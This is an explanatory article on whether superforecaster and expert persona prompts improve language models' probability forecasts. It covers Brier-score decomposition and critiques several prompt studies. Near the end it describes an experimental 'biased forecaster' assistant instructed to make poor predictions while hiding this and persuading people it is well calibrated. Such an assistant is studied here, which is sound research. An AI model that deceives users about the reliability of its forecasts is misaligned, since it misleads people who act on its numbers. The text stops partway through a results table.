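# Superforecaster and Calibrated-Expert Personas in Probability Estimates from Language Models

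## Forecaster personas and how probabilities are scored

A language model will give a probability for almost any future event when asked. People who want a good estimate often tell the model to answer as a superforecaster or a well-calibrated expert. "Superforecaster" originally meant a person with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. An instruction to take on such a role is called a persona prompt, and people use it in the hope that a model imitating a careful forecaster will also forecast carefully.

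Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a prompt that begins, "You are a superforecaster who has a strong track record of accurate forecasting." Only that sentence assigns the role. In the rest of the prompt, which runs to most of a page, Lu tells the model to minimise its Brier score, a measure of forecast error. She explains that the score depends on calibration (events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time) and on resolution (events that happen should get higher probabilities than events that don't). She supplies the question, the rules for settling it and a batch of news articles. She asks the model to start with how often similar events have happened, adjust for the news without overreacting, and use the "10 commandments of superforecasting", though the prompt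 lists nine. The model ends by giving a range and a single most likely figure, to two decimal places.

In a prompt like this, it is unclear whether the persona in the opening sentence helps, because the news articles, the scoring advice and the reasoning steps could each account for a good forecast without it. It is also unclear whether the model gives its own best estimate or the number that a superforecaster would plausibly write, and the two may differ.

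### The original superforecasters

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran at the University of Pennsylvania. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored geopolitical forecasting tournaments among five university teams. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers, and won every year. Most of the volunteers were not professionals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* mentions a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer. At the end of each year the team named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and had them work together. The first group had 60 people.

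The label "superforecaster" would mean little if the top 2% of forecasters had only been lucky, since even a coin-flipping contest has a top 2%. Lucky winners should drift back towards the average the following year, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these forecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row, over hundreds of questions.

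Researchers have tied that accuracy to a few specific habits. Good forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often similar events happened in the past, before they look at what is special about the case. The project's training course taught people to consider several such comparison classes first. Good forecasters also revise their estimates often and in small steps. Mellers and colleagues found that how often a person updated was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy, and *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) links better forecasting to small, incremental updates. Some of this can be taught. In Scientific American, the researchers describe giving an hour of training to a random half of their subjects, who then updated in smaller and more frequent steps and forecast better than the rest.

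Superforecasters are more likely than most people to write 23% rather than 20% or 25%. To test whether this precision was meaningful, the project's researchers rounded the superforecasters' predictions to the nearest ten percentage points and scored them again. The rounded predictions scored worse, which means the finer gradations carried information.

A persona prompt could at most elicit part of what made these forecasters good. A model that answers a question once can use base rates, adjust cautiously and give fine-grained probabilities, but it can't update its forecast over weeks or argue with teammates.

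(Superforecaster is also a registered trademark of Good Judgment Inc. Lu learned this after writing her paper and switched to "expert forecasters" in the text. The prompt kept the old word.)

### Stated probabilities, token probabilities and credence

A probability can be obtained from a language model in more than one way. A stated probability, also called verbalized confidence, is the one the model writes in its answer, such as "Probability: 80%". A token probability comes from the distribution the model computes at each step over the possible next pieces of text, or tokens. Anyone with access to that distribution can read off how much of it falls on "Yes" and how much on "No". The two kinds of probability need not match. For example, a model could write 80% in one reply while its distribution over a one-word answer puts 95% on "Yes".

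Either kind of probability can serve as a forecast. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a system that uses token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o and reports a Brier score of 0.186. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, and lower scores are better.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared token probabilities with stated probabilities on factual questions. They worried that training with human feedback, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, rewards answers that people prefer and can pull the token probabilities away from the actual chance of being right. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.078 when they used the model's own distribution over answers, and 0.024 when they asked it to state a probability. They had to estimate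 the distribution by drawing ten answers and counting, because several of the companies gave no direct access. With Claude 1 on science exam questions, however, the stated probabilities did worse, with a gap of 0.265 against 0.216. These models date from 2023, so the specific numbers are out of date. The distinction still matters for personas, since a role could change the number a model writes without changing the underlying distribution by the same amount, or at all.

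A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow is fairly confident of rain but far from sure.

Mellers and colleagues treat their volunteers' numbers as reports of degrees of belief, including for one-off events such as a war with no comparable past cases to count. They note that some thinkers doubt whether probabilities can apply to unique events at all. A person's stated number can usually be taken as their belief, because the tournament's rules reward honest reporting. Treating a number from a model in character as the model's own belief needs a further argument. Accuracy scores can't provide that argument, because a number may be an excellent forecast and still differ from the one the model would give out of character.

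### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so a confident miss makes the score much worse.

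An older version of the formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a yes/no question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the IARPA tournaments used this original version. The two versions are easy to confuse. In a worked example, Mellers and colleagues score a 60% forecast that comes true by writing out both terms, (1 − 0.60)² + (0 − 0.40)², but they give the result as 0.16, which is the score under the one-term formula. The correct sum is 0.32. Comparing a model's score with a human score from the tournaments therefore requires checking which version each one follows. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25 in the one-term version and 0.5 in the other, which gives a quick way to tell them apart.

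Squaring the errors has a useful consequence. Suppose an event has a true chance q and the forecaster writes p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't control the second part, and the first part is smallest when p equals q. Moving the forecast up or down from there makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

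The same algebra, applied to a whole set of forecasts, splits the score into three parts. Put the forecasts into groups that share the same probability. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in group k, pₖ the probability they share, fₖ the fraction of the group's events that happened, and f the fraction that happened over all questions. Then

BS = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is calibration error, the gap between the forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happened. The second is resolution, which is large when the groups have very different outcomes. It has a minus sign because it lowers the score. The last term is outcome uncertainty, which depends only on the questions and is the same for every forecaster who answers them. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) applies this split to Good Judgment Project data, where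 calibration error is called "reliability" even though a lower value is better.

If all the forecasts in a set are different, each group holds a single question, so its fₖ can only be 0 or 1 and resolution looks perfect regardless of what the forecaster knew. Researchers therefore pool similar forecasts into bins, which makes the split approximate.

Expected calibration error, the measure used in the figures from Tian and colleagues above, is similar to the first term. It also sorts answers into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy (some versions square the gap), but it ignores resolution. A system that guesses at random on yes/no questions and gives 50% confidence each time is useless but, as Tian and colleagues point out, gets a perfect score on this measure. A persona that makes a model vaguer can improve expected calibration error in the same way, so the measure alone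 is a poor guide to the quality of the forecasts.

Suppose a large set of questions has two halves. In one half, 70% of the questions resolve yes, and in the other, 30% do. Five forecasters answer all the questions. One can't tell the two halves apart and gives every question 50%. The other four can tell them apart perfectly and differ only in the probabilities they give.

| Forecasts for the two halves | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
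|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who writes 90% and 10% separates the questions as well as the one who writes 70% and 30%, but scores 0.25 instead of 0.21. Because of this overconfidence, the first forecaster scores no better than one who knows nothing.

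Overconfidence is also easy to correct. Replacing every 90% forecast with 70% and every 10% forecast with 30% lowers the Brier score to 0.21, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the world. Statisticians make this correction by raising the odds to a power. A 90% forecast has odds of 9 to 1, and 9 to the power 0.39 is about 2.4, which corresponds to roughly 70%. Tian and colleagues apply a correction of this type, called temperature scaling, before they compute their Brier scores. A power above 1 instead moves forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. The Good Judgment Project's formula for pooling its volunteers' forecasts could move them in either direction, depending on the exponent the team estimated from the data.

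### What a persona could change

The example suggests sorting the possible effects of a persona into three.

A persona might lead the model to use facts that it has learned but would not use when asked the bare question. Suppose those facts let a forecaster split the 70% half of the example into equal numbers of questions that come true 90% and 50% of the time, and the 30% half into equal numbers that come true 50% and 10% of the time. Resolution doubles to 0.08, and a calibrated forecaster's Brier score falls to 0.17. This forecaster also gives probabilities of 90% and 10% on some questions, but here they match how often the events happen.

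A forecaster persona might change the model's reasoning procedure. One of Lu's sample answers concerns whether US authorities would close a recall of liquid egg products by 1 October 2024. OpenAI's o3 began with a base rate of 85% for similar recalls closing within three months, subtracted ten points for possible delays and its own uncertainty, added five because this recall was small and simple, and ended at 80%. The recall did close in time. These steps follow the form that the superforecasting literature recommends, but o3 gave no source for the 85%, and a base rate that the model has made up is useless, however well the model adjusts it. Under the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini also looked for similar cases but estimated 30%. One question isn't enough to rank the two models, but it does show that models given the same role and the same steps can reach different answers.

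A persona might also change how extreme the written number is, and there is direct evidence that prompts can do this. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, co-authored by Tetlock and Mellers, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 the same 100 questions under 38 different prompts. Forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points from 50% with a plain prompt and 17.1 points away with a short superforecaster persona. This average can't show whether the forecasts reflected more insight or only more confidence, since either would move them further from 50%.

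Only the first two effects can improve resolution. If a persona turns every 70% into 90%, the same questions stay grouped together and the resolution term doesn't change. Resolution can get worse if questions that had different probabilities now share one, as happened when the researchers rounded the superforecasters' predictions. If a model could already distinguish a 62% question from a 68% one but wrote 65% for both, a persona that gets it to write the finer numbers does raise resolution. This borderline case is best counted as the model using more of its knowledge.

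A persona that changes only how extreme a model's forecasts are can still be useful, but its benefit depends on how extreme they were to begin with. In the table, a push of ten points outwards helps the forecaster who starts at 60% and 40% but harms the one who starts at 70% and 30%. The same persona could therefore help a model whose forecasts are too close to 50% and hurt one whose forecasts are already extreme enough, without adding information to either. A result from one generation of models would thus be a poor guide to the next. A user who wants only this effect can get it more easily by fitting the power formula to old forecasts whose outcomes are known.

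### What a fair test needs

To test whether a persona helps, researchers need a control prompt that differs only in lacking the persona. Schoenegger and colleagues used a control that reads "Please answer the following question with a probabilistic estimate expressed between 0% and 100%", followed by a formatting instruction and the question. Each of their other 37 prompts adds to or modifies this text. They subtracted the control's Brier score from the other prompt's score on the same question with the same model, so that question difficulty and model ability affect both scores equally. Lu's prompt can't show whether a persona helps, because she ran no version with only the opening sentence removed. She designed the prompt to compare models with one another and with human experts, and also tried a fictional script in its place.

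Even with a clean control, a persona may lead the model to write several paragraphs before giving its probability, while the control prompt produces only a number. If the persona then improves the forecasts, a request to reason step by step might have produced the same improvement. A third prompt that requests step-by-step reasoning without assigning a persona can separate the two effects.

The questions also have to resolve after the model's training data ends. Otherwise, the model may have already read the outcome, and the test would measure whether a persona helps it recall the answer rather than forecast it. In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the latest training cutoff was July 2024 and the questions resolved in December. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *ForecastBench* that even such a gap is not fully safe, because published cutoffs are usually estimates and later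 rounds of training can add newer facts. Their benchmark uses only questions whose answers nobody knows on the day the forecasts are due. News articles can also reveal the answer. Lu gathered the articles for her main set of 334 questions afterwards, filtering them by publication date, and then checked the result on 130 further questions for which she had collected the news on the day each one opened.

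Many tests also use too few questions. Lu cites a calculation in which a forecaster with considerable random noise in its probabilities beats a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments. The differences that matter for personas may be smaller than the gap between those two forecasters. In the example above, moving from 70% and 30% to 80% and 20% worsens the score by 0.01 on average, but on any single question it either improves the score by 0.05 or worsens it by 0.15. It takes about 340 independent questions for an average loss of 0.01 to be two standard errors from zero. A loss of that size matters, since the median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.096 on ForecastBench in 2024 and that of the general public scored 0.121, a gap of only 0.025. Testing more models doesn't fully make up for a shortage of questions. Four models on 100 questions give 400 forecasts per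 prompt but only 100 outcomes, and one surprising event changes all four models' scores.

Missing answers can also bias the comparison. In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the models failed to give 419 forecasts, and 38% of the refusals came under one prompt that invited the model to abstain. If a persona makes a model decline the hard questions, the model's average score will improve even if its forecasts don't, unless the researchers compare scores only on questions the model answered under both prompts.

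A study that tests many prompts has to correct for the number of tests. With 37 prompts and the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant even if none had any effect, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 85%. Schoenegger and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results by p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the prompt had no effect) and applies stricter thresholds to the smallest p-values. For one prompt out of 37 to be the only significant result, its p-value has to be below about 0.0014. They also registered their analysis plan in advance, which prevents a less obvious form of the same mistake, in which someone tries a dozen wordings of "you are a superforecaster", keeps the one with the best score, and reports that score on the same questions used to choose it.

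## Controlled tests of a superforecaster persona on real forecasting questions

Schoenegger and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a superforecaster persona improves forecasts. Neither a one-sentence persona nor a much longer one made the models measurably more accurate, although the short one made their forecasts more extreme. Other researchers have used forecaster prompts mostly to build good forecasting systems, so the effect of the persona is harder to separate from that of the rest of the prompt.

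### Two personas and 100 questions

The 100 questions came from the ForecastBench set dated 8 December 2024. Some originated on forecasting sites, such as whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. ForecastBench generates others from data series, such as whether the average temperature at a French weather station would be higher on 15 December than a week earlier. In the first study, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B every question under all 38 prompts, without news articles or other background. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero.

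The short persona reads, "You are a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions." The next sentence begins "Then provide", where the control has "Please answer the following question with". Otherwise the two prompts match. "Then" refers to no earlier step, and a model could take it as an invitation to write something before the number. Another of the 37 modified prompts is a useful second control because it begins "Take a deep breath. Then provide a probabilistic estimate" and has almost the same wording as the persona prompt after the first sentence.

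For the second study, the researchers put the same questions to the same four models and to OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, two reasoning models trained to produce hidden working before they answer. They compared 18 longer prompts with the same control. One was the long persona, which closely resembles Lu's prompt. It opens with the same "strong track record of accurate forecasting" and gives much the same advice. The model also has to list "the strongest evidence and arguments for making lower or higher estimates". Schoenegger and Tetlock had used a version of this prompt in an earlier paper. Like Lu's prompt, it combines the role with advice, so the test can't separate their effects.

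### The effect on the Brier score

The researchers preregistered a mixed-effects model as their main analysis. This regression estimates an average effect for each prompt while allowing each question and each language model its own baseline. They also ran a simpler analysis that averages the differences from the control. The table shows results from both analyses for seven of the prompts. Negative numbers are improvements, and z is the estimate divided by its standard error.

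| Prompt | Study | Main estimate | z | Average difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short superforecaster persona | 1 | −0.001 | −0.213 | −0.006 |
| Long superforecaster persona | 2 | −0.002 | −0.444 | −0.010 |
| "Take a deep breath" | 1 | −0.005 | −0.877 | −0.009 |
| Base rate first | 1 | −0.011 | −2.069 | −0.016 |
| Frequency in 100 similar cases | 1 | −0.014 | −2.563 | −0.019 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 1 | +0.030 | 5.436 | +0.025 |
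| Superforecaster-authored odds ratios | 2 | +0.023 | 4.165 | +0.016 |

In the main analysis, both personas have effects close to zero. The 95% interval runs from about −0.012 to +0.010 for the short persona and from about −0.013 to +0.008 for the long one. These intervals use a standard error of about 0.0055, calculated by dividing the estimates in the other rows by their z values (0.014 / 2.563 and 0.030 / 5.436). Multiplying the short persona's z by this standard error gives an estimate of −0.0012 before rounding.

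Taken at face value, the interval for the short persona excludes any improvement above 0.012 and any harm above 0.010. This would rule out an effect half the size of the 0.025 gap between the general public and superforecasters, but not an improvement of 0.01.

However, the main analysis appears to have compared each prompt with the average of all the modified prompts, not with the control prompt as the paper says. The 37 estimates in the first study add up to −0.002, and the 18 in the second add up to +0.002. Differences from a group's own average always cancel out like this, but differences from a control have no reason to. Also, in nearly every row of the full results, the simple difference from the control, shown in the last column, is lower than the main estimate by about the same amount, 0.005 in the first study and 0.008 in the second. Those are also the amounts by which the average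 modified prompt beat the control.

On that reading, the −0.001 means that the short persona did about as well as a typical modification. The difference from the control, −0.006 in the last column, comes from 389 forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.114, which gives a standard error of 0.0058 and a 95% interval from about −0.017 to +0.005. This interval is too narrow because the four models share the same 100 outcomes. If their scores had always moved together, the standard error would be about 0.011, and the interval would run from −0.028 to +0.016. The correct width is somewhere between these two. An improvement of 0.02 is unlikely, but one of 0.01 is quite possible.

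Even if the short persona improved on the control, the role may not have caused the improvement. Twenty-five of the 37 modified prompts had better average scores than the control. Telling the models to take a deep breath and printing the question twice each improved the score by 0.009. Laying out the same request under headings improved it by 0.005, almost as much as the persona did. The control may have been a slightly poor prompt that nearly any addition would improve.

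### Significance and the competing prompts

The main analysis also appears to correct its p-values for multiple comparisons twice. For the frequency prompt, a z of −2.563 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.010, but the column headed "p-value" shows 0.128. That is the value the Benjamini-Hochberg correction gives for the third-smallest of 37 p-values (p × 37/3). The column therefore appears to be corrected already, and the next one, headed "Adj. p", appears to correct it again.

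This doesn't change the result for the persona, whose uncorrected p-value is about 0.83, but it does change the results for other prompts. Before any correction, seven prompts fall below the usual 5% threshold, whereas the paper reports two. Four of the seven are improvements: the frequency prompt, the base-rate prompt, a request to reason step by step, and "Step-Back", which has the model name a general principle first. After a single correction, only the two prompts that the paper names remain below the threshold, and both are harmful. One asks for Bayesian reasoning, and the other has the model write five candidate answers and pick the best.

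Base-rate prompting does better in the simpler analysis, which compares each prompt directly with the control and applies a single correction. The frequency, base-rate and Step-Back prompts are all significantly better than the control. Schoenegger and colleagues treat this analysis as secondary because it ignores the grouping of forecasts by question and model. But if the main analysis used the average prompt as its benchmark, the simpler one is the only published comparison with the control and deserves more weight than they give it. The persona's effect isn't significant in the simpler analysis either (p = 0.30).

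The frequency prompt is as short as the persona and asks, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" The evidence for adding this question is better than the evidence for adding a role, but it is still modest, and the study never compared the two directly. In the second study, the researchers combined the frequency and base-rate prompts, and the combination beat the control by only 0.012, less than either had achieved alone. Some of the original gain was probably luck, since picking the best of 37 prompts usually overstates how well that prompt works.

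Two of the harmful prompts use methods associated with good forecasting. With the Bayesian prompt, the model starts from a prior probability and updates it for each new piece of information. The researchers suggest that models may have copied the surface form of Bayesian updating without the underlying skill. A persona carries a similar risk, since a model can imitate a careful forecaster's writing without having the forecaster's ability.

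Superforecasters wrote the odds-ratio prompt for ForecastBench. The model rephrases the question as a statement, gives odds for it, thinks of two or three related statements, estimates new odds assuming each is true, and then gives a final figure. The average forecast was 50% under this prompt and 38.4% under the combined base-rate and frequency prompt. The final step may have caused confusion, because it requires an odds ratio and then a number between 0 and 100. The harm from this prompt isn't significant after correction in the simpler analysis.

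Three other prompts in the second study also assign a forecaster role. One, from Anthropic's tool for improving prompts, opens by calling the model "an expert forecaster". Another includes the line "Think like a superforecaster (e.g. Nate Silver)" among seven steps of reasoning. The third begins, "You are an expert superforecaster, familiar with the work of Tetlock and others." They beat the control by 0.001, 0.004 and 0.002 respectively, well short of the average prompt's 0.008 in that study. None of the three tests the role alone, but five forecaster prompts would be unlikely to perform this unremarkably if the role had a large effect.

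### More extreme forecasts without better scores

The short persona had a clearer effect on how far forecasts were from 50%, raising the distance from 13.4 to 17.1 percentage points. Only four of the other 36 modified prompts produced more extreme forecasts than it did. The stray "Then" explains at most part of this increase, since the "deep breath" prompt also contains it and its forecasts were 14.6 points from 50%.

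The average forecast was 45.3% under both the control and the persona, so the persona didn't shift forecasts toward yes or no overall. It spread them out in both directions.

Some algebra shows what this did to the score. Let d be the distance of a forecast from 50%, positive above and negative below. Let y be +0.5 if the event happened and −0.5 if it didn't. Then

BS = 0.25 + mean(d²) − 2 × mean(d × y)

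The second term is the penalty for moving away from 50%, which applies whatever the outcome. The last term is the reward for moving in the right direction. The published averages and standard deviations imply a penalty of about 0.036 under the control and 0.049 under the persona, a rise of 0.013. The score still improved by 0.006, so the reward must have grown by about 0.019.

Suppose the persona had only moved each of the control's forecasts 16% further from 50%. That would also have raised the Brier score's penalty for distance from 50% by 0.013. The control's Brier score was roughly 0.221, which puts its reward for leaning toward the correct outcome at about 0.065, and a 16% increase adds only 0.011. The score would have worsened by about 0.002. The observed improvement of 0.006 is better than that by 0.008, which is not much more than one standard error, even using the smaller estimate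 of that error. The data are therefore compatible with a persona that added no information and only made the forecasts more extreme.

Stretching the forecasts this much barely hurts the score because the control's forecasts were already about as extreme as they should have been, and small changes near the optimum have little effect. Being more extreme didn't by itself make forecasts better or worse. Step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts almost exactly as far from 50% as the persona did and scored 0.016 better than the control. The prompt that had models choose among five candidate answers moved forecasts 17.5 points away from 50% and scored 0.028 worse than the control.

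For anyone who reads the probabilities directly, the shift in confidence matters more than one would expect from the scores. One sentence about who the model is can make it look noticeably more confident, which makes it harder to treat its answer as its own degree of belief.

### A forecaster prompt that made scores worse

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, came close to isolating the effect of a persona and found that it made forecasts worse. They used PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. The questions came from GleanGen, a prediction market in which more than 2,000 Google employees trade a currency with no cash value. The researchers left out questions about Google's internal affairs and had the model forecast as of 1 August 2022, when 78 of the events in their main set were open. They averaged eight answers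 for each event.

The "Basic" prompt describes the event and asks for a probability. The "Forecaster" prompt is identical except for an opening paragraph that describes the model as a superforecaster with a strong track record. The Brier score was 0.1221 with the Basic prompt and 0.1483 with the Forecaster prompt. On a second set of events, the scores were 0.1062 and 0.1206.

These are larger differences than Schoenegger and colleagues found for either persona, but the added paragraph, besides assigning a role, has the model outline its reasons, compare similar events and consider base rates. In a separate experiment, Pratt and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the same events twice, once asking for just an answer and once asking for reasons first. Its probabilities were consistently higher when it gave reasons. Higher probabilities alone would worsen the score here, since only about a quarter of the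 78 events happened.

The breakdown by outcome fits this explanation. The Forecaster prompt scored slightly better on events that happened (0.3334 against 0.3407) but much worse on events that didn't (0.0860 against 0.0503).

With the Basic prompt, PaLM 2 beat the human market, which scored 0.1334, but this was partly luck. The model tended to give low probabilities whatever the question, and on this market low probabilities were usually right. When the researchers reworded each event as its opposite, the model gave the events an average of 25% and their opposites an average of 60%. A consistent forecaster's two averages would add up to 100%, but these add up to about 85%.

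To correct for that, the researchers averaged the score on events that happened with the score on events that didn't, giving each group equal weight. The human market then beat every prompt, with 0.1746. The Forecaster prompt still did worse than the Basic one, by 0.2097 to 0.1955, even though the weighted score favours prompts that push probabilities up. The weighted score isn't strictly proper. When a quarter of events happen, a forecaster who believes an event has a 25% chance gets the best expected weighted score by writing 50%.

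Pratt and colleagues also had the model name a suitable expert for each event, such as an aerospace engineer for a question about SpaceX, and then answer as that expert. These forecasts scored 0.1706, much worse than those from the Basic prompt. On the weighted measure they scored 0.1860, the best of any of the team's methods with PaLM 2. Higher probabilities from the model could explain both results. The expert prompt also required a written rationale, so the test can't separate the effect of the role from that of the rationale.

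### Prompt searches that kept the persona

A superforecaster persona also scored best when Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared five short prompts they had written on a set of 200 questions for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They were choosing a prompt for a test of 14 models without news, which they ran before building a system that searches for news, reasons about it and combines several forecasts. The best prompt opens with the "expert superforecaster, familiar with the work of Tetlock" line that Schoenegger and colleagues later borrowed. Its average Brier score across the models was 0.246, compared with 0.252 to 0.279 for the others.

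The winning prompt leads the runner-up by only 0.006, and its other features could account for that lead. Its instructions require a probability "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES", offer the base rate as a fallback, and forbid any other output. The researchers added the first requirement because models sometimes refused to answer. They were looking for a prompt that worked and did not need to know which part of it helped. When Schoenegger and colleagues compared their shortened version of this prompt with a plain control, it scored only 0.002 better.

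Halawi and colleagues also compared the winning superforecaster prompt with a "scratchpad" prompt, which assigns no role and has the model list reasons for no, list reasons for yes, weigh them up and answer. On the test questions, the strongest model, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208 with the superforecaster prompt and 0.209 with the scratchpad. Averaged over all 14 models, the scores were 0.247 and 0.243. The superforecaster prompt therefore did about as well as the scratchpad, even though it involved no written reasoning. But most of the models scored close to the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would earn, so they had little skill for either prompt to bring out.

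Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, automated the search for a good forecasting prompt. His program wrote 25 prompts and scored each on 112 open questions, with recent news supplied. It then altered and combined the five best until it had tried 100 prompts. He tested the best prompts on 230 further questions. He measured agreement with the Metaculus community's forecast instead of waiting for outcomes. On the scale he used, always answering 50% earns 0, and matching the community exactly earned 38.8.

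The gains depended heavily on the model. For GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, the score rose from −6.35 with the starting prompt to 11.72 with the better of two optimised prompts. For the full GPT-4.1, it rose from 15.02 to 21.53. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, both optimised prompts did worse than the starting prompt, which scored 20.30. The prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini but not Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1.

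Wilson's search doesn't test a persona, because his starting prompt already says, "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job," and he never ran it without that line. His scoring method would also penalise a prompt that made a model more accurate than the community. The search is mainly useful as a warning about averages. If a prompt can help one model and hurt another, a persona could too. Schoenegger and colleagues report the persona's effect averaged over their models, so opposite effects in two of them would partly cancel.

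### How much the null result can show

In the first study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.227 for Llama 3.1 405B, only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. A persona can't bring out information that a model lacks, such as the weather data needed to predict whether it will be warmer in Clermont-Ferrand next week. Including such questions in the average dilutes any effect the persona has on the others.

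The lack of news is probably the most serious limitation. When Halawi and colleagues removed the news search and extra training from their system, GPT-4 with their best reasoning prompts scored 0.206, hardly better than the 0.208 it scored with the simple prompt. Giving the same model news articles improved its score to 0.186, a gain about ten times as large as the one from better reasoning prompts. A forecaster also needs more judgement when there are a dozen articles to weigh, some of them misleading, so a persona might matter more then. Wilson's questions did come with news, but his starting prompt already contained the role.

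Sample size is another limit. Given the standard error of 0.0058 found here, a test would need about 540 questions for an effect of 0.005 to be two standard errors from zero, and more if the models' errors are correlated. A single ForecastBench round now has 500 questions. An effect that small would hardly matter for a single forecast, but it could matter to someone running thousands.

### Model forecasters since 2024

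Models have improved considerably since these experiments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, autumn 2025) reported that the best model on ForecastBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081. GPT-4, released almost two years earlier, scored 0.131. The general public's median forecast had fallen in a year from second place, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd. These scores adjust for question difficulty, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures near 0.21 above.

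GPT-4.5's score also overstates its forecasting ability. On this leaderboard, models could see the current prediction-market price for market questions, and GPT-4.5 mostly copied it (its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices). GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters never answered the same questions, so the comparison between them is indirect.

Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. On a linear trend through their data, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. If a persona improves forecasts by about the 0.006 measured in 2024, waiting a few months for a better model would improve them by a similar amount.

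Forecaster personas are still in use. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people whose forecasting bots had won prizes in tournaments held in autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The organisers' default template, which entrants could change freely, gives the bot the persona of a "professional forecaster". One of the most successful builders credited good research with the biggest wins. Dhawka and colleagues also found that builders often added complexity that didn't help and tested their changes piecemeal. A persona in a winning bot is therefore weak evidence that the persona helped it win.

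The newest models in the prompt tests above date from the first half of 2025, and the results may not carry over to their successors. A model that already looks for base rates and checks its own reasoning has less to gain from a superforecaster persona. The persona could still make its forecasts more extreme, and whether that helped would depend on the model's calibration. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), reports that calibration is still a common problem in systems built on language models. The closest evidence on reasoning models comes from the second study by Schoenegger and colleagues, where adding o1 and o1-mini left the effects of the prompts "largely identical".

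## Comparing one role with another: good forecasters, poor forecasters and fictional scripts

Schoenegger and colleagues found that a superforecaster persona made almost no difference to accuracy compared with a plain prompt. This could be because assigned roles have little influence on the numbers a model writes, or because the model already forecasts as well as it can without one. Comparing a good role with a deliberately bad one helps to distinguish these explanations. If the bad role makes the forecasts much worse, roles do influence the numbers.

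Such a comparison can't show that the good role helps, though. Writing S for the average error under each prompt,

S(bad) − S(good) = [S(bad) − S(control)] + [S(control) − S(good)]

The first bracket is the harm from the bad role, and the second is the benefit of the good one. A large gap between the two roles could come entirely from the harm.

### A superforecasting assistant and a biased one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) built two forecasting assistants on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The first prompt describes "a seasoned superforecaster" who starts from base rates, weighs the evidence on both sides and gives an uncertainty interval. The second describes "a biased forecaster with a track record of terrible predictions" who must ignore base rates, take an extreme view, admit no uncertainty and choose a number far from any historical trend. This assistant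 must also hide all this and persuade people that it is a well-calibrated superforecaster.

The researchers asked each assistant to forecast six quantities that would become known at the end of December 2023. Neither assistant had internet access. The table shows how far each forecast was from the true value.

| Quantity | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% |
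| Migrants and refugees reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin network hash rate | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% |
| AI papers posted to a preprint site | −55% | +322% |
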